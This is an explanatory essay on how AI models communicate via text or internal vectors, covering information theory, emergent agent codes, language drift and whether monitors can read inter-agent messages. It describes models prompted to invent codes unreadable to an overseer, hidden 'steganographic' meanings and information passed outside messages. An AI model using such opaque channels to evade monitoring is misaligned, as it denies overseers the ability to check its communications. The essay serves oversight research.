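# Natural Language as a Readable but Lossy Channel Between AI Models

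## Text messages, vector messages and how their information is measured

A large language model is a program that reads text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Developers now often combine several models into a multi-agent system, in which one model plans a job, another carries it out and perhaps a third checks the result. These models usually send each other ordinary sentences, but they can also send the vectors (long lists of numbers) that they compute internally. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of eighteen methods for doing this, calls it latent communication. A vector can hold far more information than a word, but people can't read it without extra tools. Researchers therefore want to know what a system loses by using text, and what its overseers would lose if it switched to vectors.

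The simplest case has two models and one link. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a common version: one model reads a long document X and writes a short text Z, and a second, usually larger model reads Z and produces the answer Y. The paper cites products such as Claude Code as examples. A monitor, which can be a person or another model, reads whatever crosses the link and looks for unwanted behaviour, such as a false report or an instruction to skip a safety check. If Z is in English, the monitor and the second model read the same words, but they may not get the same information from them.

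### From a hidden state to a token and back

Language models work on tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or single characters (Quanta Magazine, 2025). The model turns each token into a vector called an embedding and passes it through a stack of layers. A layer's output vector at a given token position is called a hidden state. Each layer also computes two other vectors per position, a key and a value, which the model uses when processing later positions. The model stores these in its KV cache so that it does not have to reprocess the whole text for every new token.

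Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, set out how a model gets from there to a word:

1. The model takes the final hidden state h at the last position.
2. It multiplies h by a fixed matrix W, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary.
3. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so p = softmax(Wh).
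4. The model picks one token, either at random according to p or simply the likeliest.

The model adds that token to its text and repeats the process. When the message is complete, the receiving model looks up its own embedding for each token and computes its own hidden states and KV cache from scratch.

Nazir and colleagues also prove that, unless the matrix is degenerate, one can recover h from the full list of probabilities, up to a linear transformation. So step 3 loses nothing that was in the final hidden state, and the loss comes at step 4. Suppose the sender is diagnosing a leak and gives "valve" a probability of 55% and "pump" 40%. If it picks "valve", the receiver sees the same word it would have seen at 99%. The sender could convey its doubt by writing "probably the valve, possibly the pump". Liu also concedes that several tokens can carry more information than one, but the practical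 worry is that a message of limited length leaves the doubt out.

### How much each format can hold

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, so a 200-token message can carry at most about 3,320. (OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo has a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, according to Nazir and colleagues.) A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, occupies 65,536 bits. That is as many bits as nearly 4,000 tokens, or about twenty such messages, can carry. A KV cache is larger still because it holds vectors for every layer and every position.

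The essay *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* quotes a version of this calculation from the forecast scenario AI 2027. It lists the loss of information in text first among the reasons to expect models that reason in vectors ("neuralese") instead of words.

But this calculation gives only the maximum information a format can carry. An actual message may carry much less, just as a large hard disk may contain only zeros.

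Real English is predictable, so a typical token carries much less than 16.6 bits. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) had a Llama model predict 925 short stories token by token and measured each actual token's surprisal, based on the probability the model had given it. The average was 2.56 nats, or about 3.7 bits. At that rate, 200 tokens carry about 740 bits, less than a quarter of the limit.

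Vector messages have a similar gap. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) froze the model Llama-3.1-8B, put a single vector of 4,096 numbers in front of a text, and adjusted the vector until the model could predict the text. One vector restored up to 1,568 tokens with over 99% accuracy when the model was shown the true preceding tokens at each step. The model would have guessed some of those tokens without the vector. The vector added about 1,094 correct tokens for passages from old books and 623 for random words, compared with a maximum of about 3,860 for that model's vocabulary.

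This result shows that the extra room is real, because a model can produce hundreds of unpredictable words from one vector. But the researchers had to optimise a separate vector for every text, with the text already in hand. Models do not ordinarily produce such vectors, and the experiment does not show how full an ordinary hidden state is. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* also records the reply that tokens may simply divide the space of vectors into the bins that matter, so that whatever sampling discards was superfluous. Counting bits of storage cannot settle this, because the answer depends on what the bits are about.

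### Entropy, mutual information and the bottleneck

The entropy of a quantity Y measures the uncertainty about it before anyone has looked:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 89% of the time has an entropy of about 0.5 bits. Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about Y that comes from learning X:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains on average once X is known.

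Suppose the sender reads a fault report X with three entries, each with two equally likely values: which of two machines has stopped, whether its warning lamp is on, and whether the day or night shift filed the report. The receiver has to work out which machine has stopped and whether its motor is damaged, which together form Y. Half of stopped machines have a damaged motor, and the lamp correctly indicates whether the motor is damaged 89% of the time. The shift is unrelated to Y. H(Y) is 2 bits. The machine entry removes 1 bit of this uncertainty and the lamp entry removes 0.5, so I(X;Y) = 1.5 bits.

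The sender now writes a message Z from the report alone. The data-processing inequality states that I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y), so no wording can give the receiver more than 1.5 bits about Y. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies the inequality to language models. Anyone who holds the full context could write the message themselves and then do whatever the receiver does with it, so the best possible reader of the full context makes no more errors than the best possible reader of the message. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) cites a related theorem that measures the loss from communicating. If we score predictions by their log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth), using the message instead of the original evidence raises the lowest achievable average loss by the information about Y that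 the evidence would still add for someone who has the message. If the sender mentions the machine but leaves out the lamp, that increase is 0.5 bits.

Should the sender always mention the lamp, then? That depends on how much brevity is worth. He and colleagues state the information bottleneck principle as "compress as much as possible while being able to do the task". In symbols, one chooses the message that minimises

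I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y).

The first term counts everything the message retains about the report, the second counts what it reveals about Y, and β sets how much the second is worth relative to the first. Here is the objective for four possible messages, where the lowest number in a column wins:

| Message Z | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | β = 0.5 | β = 1.5 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
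| Machine | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −3 |
| Machine and lamp | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | −0.25 | −4 |
| Machine, lamp and shift | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.75 | −3 |

At β = 0.5 the sender should send nothing, at 1.5 it should name the machine, and at 4 it should also include the lamp. It should never include the shift, which adds one bit to the message but no information about Y.

The last row matters for oversight because "relevant" in this framework means relevant to Y, and someone had to choose Y. A monitor who suspects the night shift of filing false reports needs the entry that the efficient message drops. The message can therefore be lossless for the task but useless to the monitor, even if the sender isn't trying to deceive anyone.

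### Usable information

Mutual information counts whatever an observer with unlimited computing power could work out, so it can overstate what a real reader learns from a message. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in cipher. These have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would break the cipher, but the person who intercepts them learns nothing.

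Their remedy is to fix a family V of prediction methods that the reader is able to use. H_V(Y|X) is then the lowest average log loss that any method in V achieves when it sees X, and H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest it achieves when it sees nothing. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

If V, the set of methods a reader can use, contains every possible method, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. For a limited reader, processing a message can increase its usable information. Decrypting a message, for example, raises it from about zero to a lot. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this does not contradict the data-processing inequality, because the processing makes existing information easier to use without creating any.

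*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) uses two extensions that suit a link between models. The first counts only what the message adds to what the reader already has. The second lets the analyst score the reader's decisions, for instance by accuracy, instead of using log loss. If a message raises a reader's accuracy from 50% to 90%, it is worth 40 percentage points to that reader. The same message in French would be worth nothing to a reader who knows only English.

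Usable information also explains how a lossy summary can improve a system despite the inequality. Tran and Kiela's result assumes a model that makes perfect use of its context, and they note that the advantage can shrink or reverse when it does not. Anchan and Sen tested such a case by having a model reconcile a ledger, either in one long run or as a chain of agents that each did five steps and passed a short note to the next. They separately measured how the model degrades with length and how much a note loses, and predicted from this that the chain would win beyond a depth of about 10 steps. The chain won at 20, 50 and 100 steps, the depths they ran. The notes lost information, but this hurt performance less than the long context did. They tested only one task and one model, so the 10-step threshold may not hold for others.

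### What a vector adds for a receiver that has the text

In a model that reads text from left to right, the hidden state at a position depends only on the tokens up to that position (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026). Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, for almost all settings of a model's parameters, different prompts lead to different final states. They found no exception in billions of comparisons on six models. They also built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact prompt from the hidden states at all positions of a layer.

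If the receiver is a copy of the sender and already has the same text, it could compute the hidden state itself. Given the text, the state therefore adds zero bits of information about anything, even though it takes up 65,536 bits of storage.

It may still be worth sending. If two models both hold a large number and one of them has found its factors, the factors contain no new fact in Shannon's sense, but the other model would be glad of the saved work. The set-up in *J-Comm* (2026) is of this type: both agents receive the task, the sender runs a series of reasoning steps in vectors, and the receiver gets a selection of the results. Apart from the agents' separate role prompts, what the sender contributes there is computation. (If the two models had different training, the sender's states could also reflect things that the receiver never learned, so the argument holds strictly only for copies.)

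The same reasoning lowers the estimate of how much information many text tokens carry. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had the model Qwen3-8B work on competition mathematics and computed the entropy of its next-token probabilities before each of more than a million tokens. For just over half of the tokens, the entropy was below 0.01, so the next token was practically settled. How much information a message carries depends on what its reader already has, so a copy of Qwen3-8B with the same question and preceding text would gain almost no information from those tokens, while a reader who had never seen the question might gain a great deal.

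Vectors can therefore give the receiver new facts when the sender has private context, such as a file it has opened, a web search it has run or an instruction the receiver has not seen. In the fault-report example, suppose only the sender has read the report. Its hidden states then determine all three entries, including the shift, while the sentence "machine 2 has stopped" conveys only one. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) gives experimental evidence for this kind of transfer. Its tests included questions with the evidence split between agents, and removing or replacing the vector message changed the receiver's behaviour in the predicted direction, though the method needed an adapter trained for each task. Text could also have conveyed the other two entries if the sender had added "lamp on, night shift", which takes only a handful of tokens.

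### Three questions to ask of a message

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) uses the term "positive signalling" for when a message contains information about its sender. The test is to pick a fact about the sender and try to decode it from the message. The paper mainly uses whether the sender's own answer was correct.

Zhang and Emu call a receiver's use of a message positive listening, and test for it by comparing the receiver's predictions with and without the message. Several groups report better results from vector messages than from text, but Zhang and Emu object that neither a larger capacity nor a better score establishes that the receiver used what the sender put in. Text has the same problem. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) separates information lost in communication from failures to select and use evidence, and finds that models can struggle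 even with complete messages, so a team's wrong answer may not be due to the channel.

Whether a monitor can read a message is also a question about usable information, with the monitor as the reader. Anwar and colleagues place an auditor on the link between sender and receiver. They measure hidden content by the "steganographic gap", which is how much more a message helps the receiver than it helps a trusted model without the code.

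Almost any combination of answers is possible. If the sender and receiver had agreed that "good morning" means machine 2, the message would contain the fact and the receiver would use it, but a monitor would see only a greeting. If the sender wrote out the shift in plain English, the monitor could read it, but the receiver would have no use for it.

Liu considers readability the decisive advantage of text, which seems right as a starting point for the third question. A monitor could still get some information from vectors. If it had the sender's model and the hidden states at every position, it could run the algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues and recover the text that the sender had read. But *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) notes that in a transmitted KV cache, only the positions that come from input text correspond to tokens, and those that come from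 reasoning steps in vectors do not. A search through the vocabulary has no correct token to find at the reasoning positions, so the monitor could learn everything the sender had read and still not know what it had concluded.

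## Agents that invent their own codes

Much of the evidence on how AI systems communicate comes from small neural networks that start with no language. Researchers give these networks, or agents, a set of meaningless symbols and reward them for succeeding at a joint task, so the symbols acquire any meaning they have through training. A monitor can record every symbol, as it can with text, but there is no dictionary for them.

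### The referential game

A common test is the referential game, in which a sender has to point out one object among several to a receiver. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, ran it with photographs of 463 kinds of object:

1. The program draws two photographs, say of a dog and a car, and makes one of them the target.
2. The sender sees both, knows which is the target, and sends one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100.
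3. The receiver sees the symbol and the same two photographs in random order, and picks one.
4. If it picks the target, both agents get a reward of 1. Otherwise both get 0.

After training, the receiver picked the target in at least 99% of test games.

The game descends from the philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, explain the idea with the story of Paul Revere, who watched a Boston church for a lantern signal during the American Revolution. One lantern meant that the British were coming by land, and two meant by sea. The reverse code would have worked just as well if Revere and the man in the church had both used it. If only one of them had switched, Revere would have defended the wrong place. For Lewis, the meaning of the signal is just what the two men expect of each other, namely when one will send it and what the other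 will do on seeing it.

Such a code does not require explicit agreement (*Convention*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007). Small networks may not have expectations in Lewis's full sense, but Lepore and Stone note that his analysis of coordination also fits honeybees, whose dances direct other bees to nectar.

A code that agents invent only has to be good enough for the game they are playing. In Lazaridou and colleagues' experiment, one type of sender never used more than two symbols, even with 100 available. Two can be enough because the receiver only chooses between two photographs, and the symbols could mean "the brighter one" and "the darker one". Another type of sender used up to 58 symbols, which loosely corresponded to categories such as mammals and weapons.

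Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt the game with this second type of sender and tested the trained agents on images of random noise. The agents still succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers swapped which of two noise images was the target, the sender's most likely symbol changed for more than 99% of pairs. The symbols apparently expressed some comparison between the two inputs. A monitor who listed the photographs that went with a symbol might have wrongly concluded that it meant "mammal".

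Lazaridou and colleagues got a more readable code when they also trained the sender to name objects in English. The sender used "dolphin", for example, to pick out a stretch of sea. People who saw the two pictures and the sender's word guessed the target 68% of the time.

### Training through the channel

When two agents with no shared language have to invent a code, the sender gets no reward for a useful message until the receiver has learned to act on it, and the receiver has no reason to act on messages that don't mean anything yet. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) compared two ways of overcoming this problem.

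In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), sending a symbol is one of the actions an agent can try. The agent estimates from experience how much reward each symbol leads to and favours the one with the highest estimate. In differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), during training, the sender's network passes its message directly to the receiver's network as a real number.

The difference matters because neural networks learn from gradients. The training program calculates how a small change in each parameter (an adjustable number in the network) would change the error L, and then moves the parameter in the direction that lowers it. Suppose a sender with parameters θ outputs the number m, and the receiver gets m̂. The chain rule of calculus gives

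∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂m̂ × ∂m̂/∂m × ∂m/∂θ.

The first factor is how the receiver's error would change if the message were slightly different, and the last is how the sender's parameters affect its output. The middle factor depends on the channel. If the channel turns every positive m into 1 and everything else into 0, raising m from 0.30 to 0.31 leaves the channel's output at 1. The middle factor is then zero, which makes the whole product zero, so the sender gets no correction from the receiver's error.

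DIAL avoids this by passing m through the logistic function, a smooth curve between 0 and 1, where the same small step moves the message from 0.574 to 0.577. It also adds random noise during training, which pushes messages towards 0 or 1. As a result, little information is lost when DIAL switches to the hard cut-off after training and the agents exchange only bits.

Foerster and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a simple game. The sender and the receiver each see a bit, the sender sends a one-bit message, and the receiver chooses between two actions. The reward is +1 or −1, depending on whether the sum of the two observed bits and the action is even or odd. Until the receiver responds to messages, the average reward for every message is zero, so RIAL gives the sender no signal favoring either message. DIAL's gradient depends on what the receiver saw and did in each round, so it does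 not average out to zero and learning can begin.

Their larger tests included a riddle about prisoners. Each day a warden takes one prisoner at random to a room with a light switch, their only means of communication. A prisoner in the room can declare that everyone has been there, which frees them all if true and is fatal if false. In the four-prisoner version, a single prisoner has 4^88,572 possible policies. With three prisoners, both methods found an optimal policy within 5,000 games, though DIAL was faster when the agents shared parameters. With four, DIAL with shared parameters did best, while RIAL without shared parameters did no better than agents that could not communicate.

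In another test, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to name the other's digit after exchanging four one-bit messages. Agents trained with DIAL learned a binary code for the digits, while those trained with RIAL failed to learn the task.

Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) observe in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* that a continuous channel turns the agents into "a single large network". The vector passed between them is in effect another layer of activations, and each agent has access to the other's internal states. On this view, only the discrete bottleneck makes them separate agents.

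This matters for latent communication, where models still exchange vectors after training. Monitoring such a link is much like trying to read a hidden layer inside one model. The comparison fits best when both sides are trained in a single run, as in DIAL.

DIAL's own agents are easier to inspect because they end up sending bits. Foerster and colleagues recorded 1,000 games of the three-prisoner riddle and worked out the code. After the second day, the switch positions showed whether one or two prisoners had already visited. The code was easier to work out because the researchers knew everything each agent had seen and it had only one bit.

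### What made a code compositional

*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a discrete channel is enough to make a code readable. The experiment used 64 objects, each with one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four styles, such as dotted or filled. An answerer saw the object. A questioner could not see it, but had a task such as "find the colour and the shape". In each of two rounds, the questioner sent one symbol and the answerer sent one back. The questioner then named the two attributes.

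The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the objects and varied the number of symbols. Every version got 100% on the objects it had trained on, but the codes and the results on new objects were very different:

| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer's memory | Both attributes right on new objects | Part of the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% | "14, 31" and "40, 1" both mean a red filled triangle |
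| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% | X asks for style and shape together; an answer's meaning depends on the task and the round |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% | X asks for colour, and the answer 1 then always means blue |

With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair of symbols that identified the whole object. There are 4,096 possible pairs and only 64 objects, so it could use several names for the same object. The agents had no agreed name for an object they had never encountered.

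The agents had enough symbols to use one question for each of the three attributes and one answer for each of the twelve values, but they used them differently. Because there are only three possible pairs of attributes, the questioner could identify the whole task with its first symbol, which made its second unnecessary. The answerer used its two replies jointly to pick one of 16 combinations of values, so neither reply had a meaning of its own.

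For the last version, Kottur and colleagues cut the answerer's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. The answerer could no longer tell the first round from the second, so each reply had to answer the question just asked. As a result, the agents developed a compositional code, which expresses each part of a meaning separately. To learn the shape and colour of a red filled square, the questioner sent Y and got 2 (square), then sent X and got 4 (red). The symbol 2 would have meant purple in reply to X.

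A monitor could read this last code with a dictionary of twelve entries, and the same dictionary would work for objects that nobody had seen before. The first code needs an entry for every pair of symbols in use. Agents using either code scored 100% in training, so a developer who looked only at task success could not tell which kind had emerged.

The experiment held out only about 13 objects, a fifth of the total, and its last version changed vocabulary and memory at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Good results on new objects also don't guarantee a readable code. Lazaridou and Baroni cite several later studies in which agents handled new combinations without a compositional code.

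Other designs have produced codes that are easier for people to interpret. In *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces* (2021), agents placed their tokens in a continuous space, where distance can reflect similarity of meaning. People could interpret unlabelled tokens in a reference game. But *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) describes the interpretability of languages that agents invent as a notable gap, and says that even methods aimed at more human-like codes leave a lot of manual analysis.

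### Messages that the receiver ignores

A monitor who decodes a message may still misjudge its role. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling (sending informative messages) from positive listening, and shows that an agent can signal positively without its partner listening positively. Zhang and Emu later apply this distinction to language models.

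Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on games in which each agent chooses an action and a table gives the payoffs for each combination of actions. The payoffs changed at random each round, and both agents could see them and send a symbol before acting. One agent's symbols came to predict its next action, so it appeared to be announcing its plans.

The researchers then varied the message and checked whether the other agent's choice changed. Changing the message had practically no effect in 89% of games with two actions and 99.9% of games with eight. They also trained new agents while replacing their messages with random symbols before delivery, so the agents could not communicate. In the two-action game, the mutual information between an agent's original message and its own action was still 0.20, the same as in normal training.

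So the signalling could not have developed because it was useful. Lowe and colleagues attribute it to the network's design, in which the outputs for actions and messages shared earlier layers, and those layers sorted inputs by the action the agent was about to take. When the researchers gave messages a separate network, the mutual information fell to 0.03. The receiver had little use for the messages, since it could predict the other agent's action about as well from the payoffs.

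A monitor could still use such messages to predict what the sender will do, but blocking them would not change the receiver's behaviour. Agents can also pass information outside their messages. Lazaridou and Baroni describe agents that did this through the number of turns they took before ending the game, regardless of the symbols they sent, so someone who read only the symbols would have missed the information.

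### Models that already know English

Today's agents usually start from a model that has learned English, and further training can make them drift away from it. Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) studied what such models do without further training in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*. Four models that process both images and text played a referential game, in which a sender describes a target image and a receiver tries to pick it out of ten candidates. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The senders used ordinary English, a concise code of their own, or a code meant to be unreadable to an overseer.

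GPT-4o sometimes invented words without being told to. When it had to describe an image in one word of ordinary language, it made up a new word in 46% of cases for flags and 64% for geometric scenes. When it could use two or more words, it almost never invented any. Pressure for brevity also shapes human vocabularies, including colour names.

When asked for a concise code, pairs of GPT-4o models identified 89% of flags from descriptions about ten characters long, compared with 79% in ordinary English. Receivers that did not know about the code scored roughly 10 to 15 percentage points lower on flags and 30 to 40 points lower on geometric scenes.

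For the opaque codes, these are the results when GPT-4o played every role:

| Images | Receiver has the sender's code | Receiver makes its own code | Overseer, unaware of any code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 98% | 71% | 53% |
| Photographs | 97% | 60% | 48% |
| Geometric scenes | 85% | 56% | 25% |

The difference between the first and last columns, which is similar to the steganographic gap of Anwar and colleagues, ranges from 45 to 60 points. That is large, but even the overseer did well above chance, so the codes still leaked some information.

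The middle column is more surprising because these receivers had never seen the sender's code. Similar models seem to invent similar codes. When Pixtral sent opaque descriptions of flags, a Pixtral receiver with its own code got 62% right and a GPT-4o receiver only 29%, even though GPT-4o was the strongest model in the ordinary-English game and Pixtral the weakest. A Pixtral overseer that had not been told about the code got 22%. This suggests a monitor may do better if it comes from the same family as the agents and is told to expect a code, though the paper does not separately test the effect of telling it.

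Fifteen people also played as receivers, using GPT-4o's descriptions of invented flags. They got 85% right with ordinary English and 31% with the opaque code, both limited to five words. They got 43% right with the concise code, but it was limited to one word, so some of that drop may come from length alone.

These models wrote opaque codes because the researchers asked for them, so the results are weak evidence about whether agents would do so unprompted. The overseers also had to judge each description without knowing that a code existed. A real monitor could collect many messages and compare them with what the agents did next, as Foerster and colleagues did with their prisoners. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones might be better at both inventing and breaking codes.

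## A translation chain whose English middle step decays

Models that start out with English can lose it if further training rewards only the result of a joint task, even when no one asks them to invent a code. Researchers call this language drift. Lee, Cho and Kiela measured it in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), using a chain of two translation models where they could compare every message with a correct English sentence.

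### How the chain learns

Model A translates French into English, and model B translates A's English into German. Both were small networks of an older type that reads a sentence one token at a time. They first learned to translate separately, from TED talks. Lee and colleagues then trained them together on captions of 30,000 images, which exist in all three languages:

1. A reads a French caption and writes an English message.
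2. B reads the message and assigns a probability to the correct German caption.
3. The training program adjusts B to make that caption more probable.
4. A gets the logarithm of the same probability as its reward R.

The message consists of discrete tokens, which block the gradient from B to A. Lee and colleagues therefore used a policy-gradient method called REINFORCE, which needs only the reward. A samples a message at random from its own probabilities, and a separate estimate R̄ predicts what the reward will be. Each token then contributes

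(R − R̄) log p(token | earlier tokens, French caption)

to the quantity that the program maximises. If the reward is −10 and the estimate was −12, the difference is +2, and the program makes every token of that message more likely in future. If the reward is −15, it makes them all less likely. Because A gets one reward for the whole message, a useless word in a successful message also becomes more likely.

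The researchers did not use the English captions in this training. They used them only to score A's messages with BLEU, a standard measure for translations. BLEU counts how many of a translation's short word sequences, usually of one to four words, also occur in a reference translation, and it penalises translations that are too short. A perfect match scores 100. BLEU gives low scores to paraphrases, such as "a toddler on a boulder" for "a child sitting on a rock", but paraphrase alone is unlikely to explain a large fall on the same captions.

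Joint training raised the German score from 16.3 to 24.5 and lowered the English score from 27.2 to 12.4. For a French caption about a child sitting on a rock, one version of A wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken". From this, B produced, word for word, the correct German sentence.

### Why the English decays

A's message affects its reward only through what B can decode. If B learns to translate "punk" as "Kind", A gets the same reward for writing "punk" as for writing "child". This version of A used "punk" in 15 of the 35 test captions whose English reference contained "child". No training text linked the two words, so A and B must have developed this meaning during joint training.

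Training starts from English, but nothing in the reward brings the messages back to it once they have drifted. Random sampling keeps producing variations, some of which happen to coincide with a good German result. A then uses these more often, B learns to interpret them, and the new usage persists. Lee and colleagues also suggest that grammar deteriorates first because A mainly has to convey content. Their word counts only partly support this. On the TED talks, the drifted model reproduced 36% of the full stops in the reference but only 17% of the verbs.

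The drift improved the German translations only a little. When the researchers trained B alone and left A unchanged, the German score reached 22.4, so about three-quarters of the improvement required no change to the English. Training A as well raised the German score by about 2 more points but lowered the English score by nearly 15.

### Penalties and imitation

The first remedy adds a language-model term to A's reward:

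R = log p_B(German caption | message) + β log p_LM(message).

Here p_LM is the probability a separate model of ordinary English assigns to the message, and β sets its weight. The second remedy, grounding, adds a term for how well an image-retrieval model can match the message to the photograph the caption describes.

| Training in Lee and colleagues' experiment | German BLEU | English BLEU |
|---|---|---|
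| Before joint training | 16.3 | 27.2 |
| B only | 22.4 | 27.2 |
| Both, German reward only | 24.5 | 12.4 |
| Both, with grounding | 26.2 | 14.2 |
| Both, with language model | 27.7 | 23.6 |
| Both, with language model and grounding | 28.1 | 24.8 |

The constraints improved the German as well as the English, so making the messages readable did not hurt performance on the task here. Lee and colleagues think the constraints helped by narrowing the range of codes the pair could develop.

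The language-model term rewards fluency, but a fluent message can still lose its meaning. With this term alone, A's messages were slightly more probable as English than with both terms, but they matched the reference less well. An old man in a black jacket became "a old man in a jacket", and the colour was missing from B's German too. Lee and colleagues also give an invented example in which an agent means "2 elephants and 1 lion" but sends "democracy is a political system". That sentence would score well under a language model but should score poorly under an image model. Grounding needs a picture and can only check what the picture shows.

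Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, used the same translation game with a method that needs neither images nor a separate language model. It repeats four steps:

1. Copy the current A, called the student, to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher together with a copy of B on the German result, for 4,000 steps.
3. Have the teacher translate French captions, and train the student to imitate these translations for 200 steps.
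4. Train B for 300 steps on the new student's messages.

The idea comes from research on how human languages evolve as each generation learns from a limited sample of the previous generation's speech. Regular patterns survive this process better than irregular ones. In most rounds, the student's messages were indeed more probable as English than its teacher's.

Without protection, joint training in this version raised the German score from 15.7 to 27.1 and cut the English score from 29.4 to 14.5. With seeded iterated learning, German reached 28.3 and English stayed at 29.4. A simpler method, mixing ordinary translation examples into the joint training, came close, with 27.4 for German and 29.7 for English. Giving those examples more weight raised the English score to 30.8 but lowered the German score to 24.6.

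The model trained with seeded iterated learning still wrote some bad messages despite good average scores. It described a couple fishing at the beach as "going to the beach" and a man climbing a rock wall as "a man that the datawall of the datad". In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) combined the two methods because mixing in examples could fail late in training and seeded iterated learning fit human text less well.

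When Lu and colleagues stopped seeded iterated learning partway through training and continued with ordinary joint training, the English score fell sharply while the German score kept rising. The method had held back the drift without removing its cause. A monitor who finds the messages readable at one point therefore can't assume they will stay readable if training continues without the method.

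### True sentences with a private meaning

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) tested whether people could understand agents that had learned to talk to each other. A speaker and a listener trained together on a referential game with pairs of similar cartoon scenes, and people then took the listener's place. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

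| How the speaker learned | Success with training partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, starting without English | 98% | 50% |
| Human captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Captions first, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the caption model | 79% | 69% |
| Captions and reward together | 94% | 71% |
| Fixed caption model, with reward used to choose among its captions | 83% | 86% |

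Success with the training partner was a poor predictor of success with people. The last design did best with people because its captions came from a frozen model, so the reward could not alter the English. The model proposed 20 captions, and a second component learned to choose the one that best distinguished the target. This works only if one of the 20 is suitable, which Lazaridou and colleagues concede is less likely with a more general language model.

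They distinguish three kinds of drift. In structural drift, the grammar breaks down. In semantic drift, the words no longer fit what they describe, as with "punk". In pragmatic drift, a person interprets the message differently than the agents do.

One experiment tested whether pragmatic drift can occur by itself. The speaker could choose only from captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. When the reward trained only the choice of caption, the listener picked the right picture 88% of the time and people did so 92% of the time. When the reward also trained the networks that processed the images for both agents, the listener's success rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one round, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only guess, but the listener chose correctly. The two agents may have come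 to use the sentence to mean a yellow hat or a darker picture.

A monitor who checked that message for grammar and truth would find nothing wrong. The private meaning can be detected only by comparing how well the partner and an outsider do with the same messages. Anwar and colleagues' steganographic gap is based on this comparison, which here reveals a meaning that nobody had set out to hide. But the effect was modest, since people still understood most of the messages.

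### The Facebook negotiation agents

The best-known case of language drift comes from *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), a study by Facebook's AI laboratory. Two agents had to divide books, hats and balls between them, and neither knew what the items were worth to the other. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. One agent then practised against another, with its score as the reward.

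The paper reports in one sentence that updating both agents "led to divergence from human language". The researchers prevented this by keeping the second agent fixed, so that it continued to respond as it had learned to from human data, and by training the learning agent on human dialogues once after every four reward-based updates. The learning agent's perplexity on human messages, which measures how poorly it predicts them, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. It scored an average of 7.1 out of 10 against an agent that only imitated people, which scored 4.2.

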